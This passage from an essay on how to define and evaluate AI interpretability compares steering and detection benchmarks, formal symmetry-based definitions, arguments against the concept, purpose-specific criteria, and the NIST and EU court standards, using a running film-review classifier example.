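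For each of 500 concepts per test, the models Gemma 2 2B and 9B answered ordinary requests while each method tried to steer them. Another language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a method gains nothing by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the request.

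Prompting had the highest average score, at 0.894. The finetuning methods scored between 0.615 and 0.741. ReFT-r1, a new method that learns from labelled examples how to change the model's activations, scored 0.543, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.165.

The ranking changed when the task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. A simple method that compares a model's average activations on texts with and without the concept had an AUC of 0.942, slightly above the 0.929 from asking a language model. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.695, or 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples to pick the best feature. The features picked this way were no better for steering, where they scored 0.157. So usefulness for one task didn't carry over to another, even with the same concepts and models.

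Some of the poor steering results were due to bad labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features using users' topic tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several of the sites, sparse autoencoders then did about as well as one of the finetuning methods in AxBench, but worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting is a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions. They call steering with features "controlled damage" and doubt it will be much use in products, but value it as a way to check whether a feature's label is right.

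Some newer methods beat prompting on some tests. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that imitates a prompt's effect on a model's activations. It beats prompting on two of AxBench's four test sets, though on one of those two the answers became noticeably less relevant to the request. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) loses to prompting on AxBench but beats it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. These results show that the methods can control models, but they don't show that anyone understands the models better, because a developer can learn from examples which way to push the activations without knowing why it works.

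### Understanding without an immediate use

The main objection to judging research by its uses is that nobody knows in advance which research will turn out to be useful, so demanding applications now could stop researchers from developing the techniques that matter most. The computer scientist David Bau made this case in a 2025 essay defending curiosity.

Some of Orgad and colleagues' own examples support him. Researchers studying how language models pick up patterns from their prompts found attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. This finding later influenced the design of Mamba, a new type of network. The methods for editing facts grew out of a study that described some of a network's layers as a kind of memory but suggested no particular action. A reviewer who insisted on a validated application would have rejected that study.

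Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't disagree. They accept that not all work has to be actionable, at least not immediately, but they want the field to keep track of actionability because they expect this to increase its impact. They add that researchers who want practitioners to adopt their methods still have to prove that these methods beat the alternatives, since many lines of research lack decisive evidence of this.

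This reply is reasonable, but it makes the proposal more modest than it first appears. A study with no application can still be good research, so actionability can't be the only test of a good explanation. It works better as a test of particular claims. Someone who says a method will help developers control a model should compare it with prompting, but if they only claim to have found out how a model does something, they need evidence that the account is true.

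## Whether one definition could settle the standard

If different claims about explanations need different kinds of evidence, researchers could avoid many arguments by agreeing on what "interpretable" means. Lipton asked only that people choose a definition before claiming that a model meets it. Others have since proposed adopting one definition for everybody, abandoning the word, or defining it separately for each purpose.

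### One formal definition

A single definition is hard to agree on and may not be enough to settle the standard. In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) tried to give the technical and social sciences a shared vocabulary, starting from a round table with invited experts. Some earlier authors had treated "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, but more had distinguished them. Some used "transparent" for Lipton's decomposability, and others used it to mean "interpretable". Graziani and colleagues define interpreting a system as translating, exposing and commenting on how it generates its outputs, so that a human can understand the whole process. Two teams could accept this definition and still disagree about how to test whether someone understands the process.

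In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) want an "actionable" definition, meaning one that researchers can test and use to design models. Orgad and colleagues use "actionable" differently, for research that guides people's actions. Barbiero and colleagues propose four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires something to stay the same when something else changes.

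Inference equivariance requires that a user can correctly predict the model's outputs. The test compares two ways of getting from an input to an answer. In the first, the user puts the input into her own terms and works out the answer from her mental picture of the model. In the second, the model produces an output, which is then translated into her terms. The model passes if both give the same answer for every possible input, which for the film-review classifier means checking eight combinations of words.

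Barbiero and colleagues call this ability essential but not enough. Checking every input is usually impossible. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. The translation into the user's terms may also be faulty, and even a user whose predictions are all correct may not understand how the model behaves internally. The other three conditions address these problems.

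Information invariance reduces the number of cases to check. It requires a summary of the input that is much smaller than the input but keeps everything relevant to the output. If X is the input, Z the summary and Y the output, the test is whether

I(Y; X | Z) = 0

where I is the amount we learn about Y from X when we already know Z. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 possible reviews of 100 words. For the film-review classifier, the presence or absence of the three listed words is a good enough summary, which leaves only eight cases.

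Barbiero and colleagues think feature attribution, which includes most heat-maps, fails this condition. A heat-map scores parts of the original input, but it doesn't guarantee a short summary containing everything that matters. A reader learns from explanation B that "streaming" mattered in one review, but not that she can ignore all but three words in every other review. This is a fair criticism of anyone who offers heat-maps as a way to understand a whole model. But many of these methods are only meant to explain one output at a time, and the argument doesn't show that they do that badly.

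Concept-closure invariance concerns translation between a model's variables and a user's words. Barbiero and colleagues treat a concept as some words paired with the objects they describe. A translation is sound if the new word picks out the same objects, so we can translate "black" into French as "noir" but not as "un". A label is wrong if some object fits the model's variable but not the user's word, or the reverse. For example, "praise" would be the wrong label for the classifier's "streaming" variable, because the review "Dull, streaming" fits the variable but isn't praise. By this standard, even a small decision tree is uninterpretable if it works on individual pixels, because people don't describe pictures in terms of pixels.

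Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class of models that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is present. A student can only reason about weighted sums, while a researcher can also handle a sum that bends at some point. We can put numbers to this. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let the model compute

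s = 4(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) − 2

and convert s to a probability with the film-review classifier's formula. The student can use 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, which is right unless both inputs are 1. In that case she gets a sum of 6 and expects a probability of 0.998, but the model's sum is −2 and its probability is 0.119. The researcher can subtract 8 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is zero unless both inputs are 1, and get every case right. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

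### How much depends on the user

Some researchers think interpretability can't have a universal mathematical definition because it depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of the four conditions in their definition already refer to a particular user. The definition can stay the same while what counts as interpretable varies from user to user, as "within reach" has one meaning even though people's arms differ in length.

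This is a good reply, but Barbiero and colleagues assume that we already know which models the user can reason about. For a real nurse or loan applicant, evaluators would have to do the hard work of finding this out by experiment. Barbiero and colleagues also conclude that a user can predict any model that fits the way she reasons, but the apartment-price experiments give us reason to doubt this. Participants predicted a weighted sum well when it had two features, but badly when it had eight. We could say that the eight-feature model was outside the class they could reason about, but we would know this only from the experiment.

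The conditions don't guarantee faithfulness either, although Barbiero and colleagues say it follows from concept-closure invariance. They define a model by the probabilities it gives to different outputs, so two procedures that always give the same outputs count as the same model. The person who wrongly believes that the film-review classifier stops as soon as it finds "streaming" still predicts all eight labels correctly, uses the right three words and reasons with simple rules. The classifier therefore seems to meet all four conditions for her, even though her belief is false. Treating the classifier's running total as another concept would expose the error, but the conditions don't require this.

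A model can also meet the conditions when most of its computation happens in a black box. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first converts an image into concepts that people use, and a second part computes the output from them. Barbiero and colleagues say that this design guarantees concept-closure invariance. The user may fully understand the second part without knowing how the network recognised the concepts. At the extreme, a network that always agreed with people about which reviews were positive could use "positive" as its only concept. The step from concept to output would be trivial, and the network would seem to pass every test although nobody knew how it worked.

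Barbiero and colleagues present the four conditions as a hypothesis and accept that researchers may need to add others. They ask other researchers to check whether existing criteria for interpretability follow from these conditions. If so, researchers could use the conditions to say exactly what a method achieves, but they would still have to decide which users to test it on.

### Dropping the word

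The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, we can't tell whether a formal definition captures it. This is a problem for Barbiero and colleagues if they want to describe what people already mean by the word, but less of one if they are just proposing a useful new meaning.

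Krishnan also argues that interpretability is often a means to another goal, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. People who ask for an interpretable model have already settled on one solution and may overlook better ones. She thinks they should discuss the goal itself where possible, which suggests testing directly whether a model meets it.

A doctor who acts on a model's diagnosis needs a good reason to believe it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes Krishnan's view that a sufficiently reliable process provides that reason, even if nobody can explain the process. An account of how the model works may not help. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, a summary of Krishnan's paper, quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons fired.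 The description may be correct about what caused the answer, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe the answer.

A regulator can check for discrimination by comparing a model's decisions across groups. If this reveals a bias, developers have ways to reduce it without understanding the model. Similarly, an editor who wants correct labels can test the film-review classifier on a few hundred reviews and count the mistakes, without choosing between explanations A and B.

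Buijsman objects that an accurate model doesn't guarantee good decisions, because people may use it badly. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with an AI that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another experiment, 181 recruiters evaluated job candidates, and those whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. Buijsman concludes that even people who care only about outcomes should often want explanations.

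These experiments are good evidence against judging a system by the model's accuracy alone. But they don't show that explanations would have helped, and experiments that did provide explanations have had mixed results. Krishnan could also reply that we should measure the recruiters' final decisions, which still tests the goal directly. Buijsman's own conclusion is fairly close to this. He accepts that current explanations usually fall short, and thinks that what matters is whether people can explain the final decision. A recruiter can do this without explaining the AI, as long as the AI supports her judgement and doesn't largely replace it.

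Starting from the goal doesn't rule out interpretable models. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) starts from two goals that opaque medical models may make harder to achieve: working reliably in new settings and helping clinicians make good decisions. It then considers interpretable design as one way to achieve them, alongside post-hoc explanation and relying on the model's proven reliability.

### Goals that nobody can measure

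Krishnan's approach is hardest to apply when we can't measure the goal. Participants in the 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, that Stumpf and colleagues describe discussed loans as an example. A lender learns whether the people it accepts repay their loans, but not whether the people it refuses would have. Suppose it refuses 100 applicants from each of two districts, and 80 from the first would have repaid but only 40 from the second. The model has treated good applicants from the first district much worse, but the lender's records of the refusals don't show it.

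The lender could find out whether the applicants its model rejects would repay by lending to a random sample of them and accepting the losses, but the hospitals in the pneumonia study couldn't ethically send asthmatics home to see how many died. When such an experiment would be unethical, information about how a model works may be the best evidence available. If we learn that an applicant's district affects her score, we have a reason to look for bias. But we can rely on an explanation only if it is faithful, so we still need a definition and a test of faithfulness even if we never use the word "interpretable".

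Sometimes an explanation is itself part of the goal. The seminar participants mention informational fairness, which concerns whether someone got enough accurate information about a process. Buijsman cites arguments that people need explanations to stand up for themselves and to share in decisions about their care. If a lender tells a refused applicant that its model is right 95% of the time, she still can't tell whether it was wrong about her.

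Krishnan's advice therefore works well for goals we can measure, but it doesn't remove the need for explanations elsewhere. In a passage Pedeferri quotes, she acknowledges that she hasn't made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

### One definition for each purpose

A third option is to keep the word but let its meaning depend on what people want to do. This extends Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice to match the evaluation to the claim. The Dagstuhl participants didn't propose separate definitions of "interpretable", but they did choose different criteria for different uses of explanations:

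| Use | Most important | Less important |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a system | The auditor's actual understanding and stated trust; explanations that are faithful, stable and cover many cases | How well people perform with the AI, and how much they rely on it |
| Improving a model | Performance and the quality of the explanations | Users' satisfaction |
| Choosing which patient gets an intensive-care bed | Choosing the right patient and relying on the AI appropriately | Understanding the AI, which the participants consider optional to measure |

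An auditor wants to know whether a system meets certain requirements, such as not discriminating. It doesn't matter for her purpose whether the system could help her do its job better. An engineer repairing a model cares about its performance, but an improvement after the repair doesn't show that the explanations helped, since she might have found the fault without them. The participants therefore recommend comparing repairs made with explanations to repairs made without them.

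They sketch such an experiment for a model that sorts images of tumours into five types. Experts would see 20 images, including about three that the model had misclassified, and correct its answers with or without explanations. The researchers would then retrain the model on the corrections and check whether it had become more accurate.

The seminar's criteria also show how easy it is to choose badly. The participants want an auditor to report that she trusts the system, but a good explanation can reveal a serious fault, and then she should trust the system less. They also require stability, so that similar inputs get similar explanations. This can conflict with faithfulness, as with the decision tree that uses income for a 40-year-old and savings for a 41-year-old.

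The main objection to having a definition for each purpose is that there may be too many definitions. Speith counted nearly 250 properties, and although some are the same property under different names, the number of definitions could still grow large. A developer could then run several tests and announce whichever purpose the explanation happened to suit. Researchers could prevent this by naming the purpose before testing.

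Explanations that serve several purposes at once are harder to evaluate. The seminar participants imagine a system that screens job applicants. A rejected applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision, while a union may want to know whether the system relies on protected characteristics. An explanation that satisfies the applicant may be no use to the union, so the company would have to test it for each purpose and report both results. This is more work than applying a single definition, but it would answer both questions.

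### Definitions in official texts

Regulators and courts have had to choose definitions before researchers have agreed on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI risk management framework with general definitions for use in any field. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its intended purpose. Explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why.

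An earlier draft (NIST, 2021) defined the terms differently. Explainability was whether people could easily understand how a model operates, and interpretability was whether they could use its output to make a meaningful decision. An obvious way to test interpretability under the draft definition is to give people the output and see how well they decide. It is less clear how to test it under the 2023 definition. NIST leaves specific measures and thresholds to human judgement and is now revising the framework.

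In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union started from a purpose instead. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law gave her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

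The Court held that this right exists mainly so that people can contest automated decisions. The customer was therefore entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the company couldn't use the system's complexity as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give them to the relevant authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Austrian court still has to decide her case, but the ruling binds other national courts facing a similar question.

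The Court didn't define "interpretable", but its standard combines faithfulness and ease of understanding, two properties that researchers test separately. The claim about equal weights was easy to understand, but it would fail the standard if it didn't describe the procedure that led to the refusal.

The suggestion about different data is weaker than the rest of the standard. An account can correctly describe which changes to the data would have altered a result without revealing the procedure, as the false account of the film-review classifier does. This may be enough for a customer who wants to find a mistake in her data, but not for one who wants to object to the procedure.

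### Explanations A and B under each standard

The table applies the standards to the review "A superb film, now streaming", which the film-review classifier labels positive. Explanation A marks "superb" and explanation B marks "streaming". Someone contesting the label under the EU Court's standard would need more information than either highlight provides, because deleting either word alone leaves the label unchanged.

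| Standard | Test | Which explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, in the sense of simulatability | Can a person work through the whole model by hand? | Neither; the classifier passes without them |
| A proxy measure, such as length | Count the marked words | Neither; each marks one word |
| Understandable to a human | Have people use the explanation in a chosen task | Depends on the task |
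| Plausibility | Ask people which explanation is more convincing | A |
| Faithfulness | Delete the marked word, or keep only that word, and see how the probability changes | B |
| Aligned faithfulness | Find out what readers infer, and check whether it is true of the model | B if they infer "this word counted most"; neither if they infer "only this word counted" |
| Simulation | Check whether readers predict other outputs better than they could without the explanation | B on all seven other combinations of words; A on some smaller sets |
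| Correct account of the mechanism | Change an internal part and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies | Neither; they don't describe internal parts |
| Usefulness for improving the model | Compare repairs made with and without the explanation | B |
| Usefulness for checking a label | Compare people's decisions with and without the explanation | Possibly A |
| Usefulness for auditing | Check understanding, faithfulness, stability and coverage | B for faithfulness, but neither covers enough cases |
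| The four formal conditions | Check each condition for a chosen user | Neither; the classifier can pass, but a single highlight doesn't summarise everything that matters |
| No definition of "interpretable" | Measure the goal directly, for example by counting wrong labels | Neither; the test doesn't need them |
| NIST's 2023 definition of interpretability | No specific test | Unclear |
| The EU Court's standard | Can the person understand the procedure actually applied, and contest the result? | Neither by itself |
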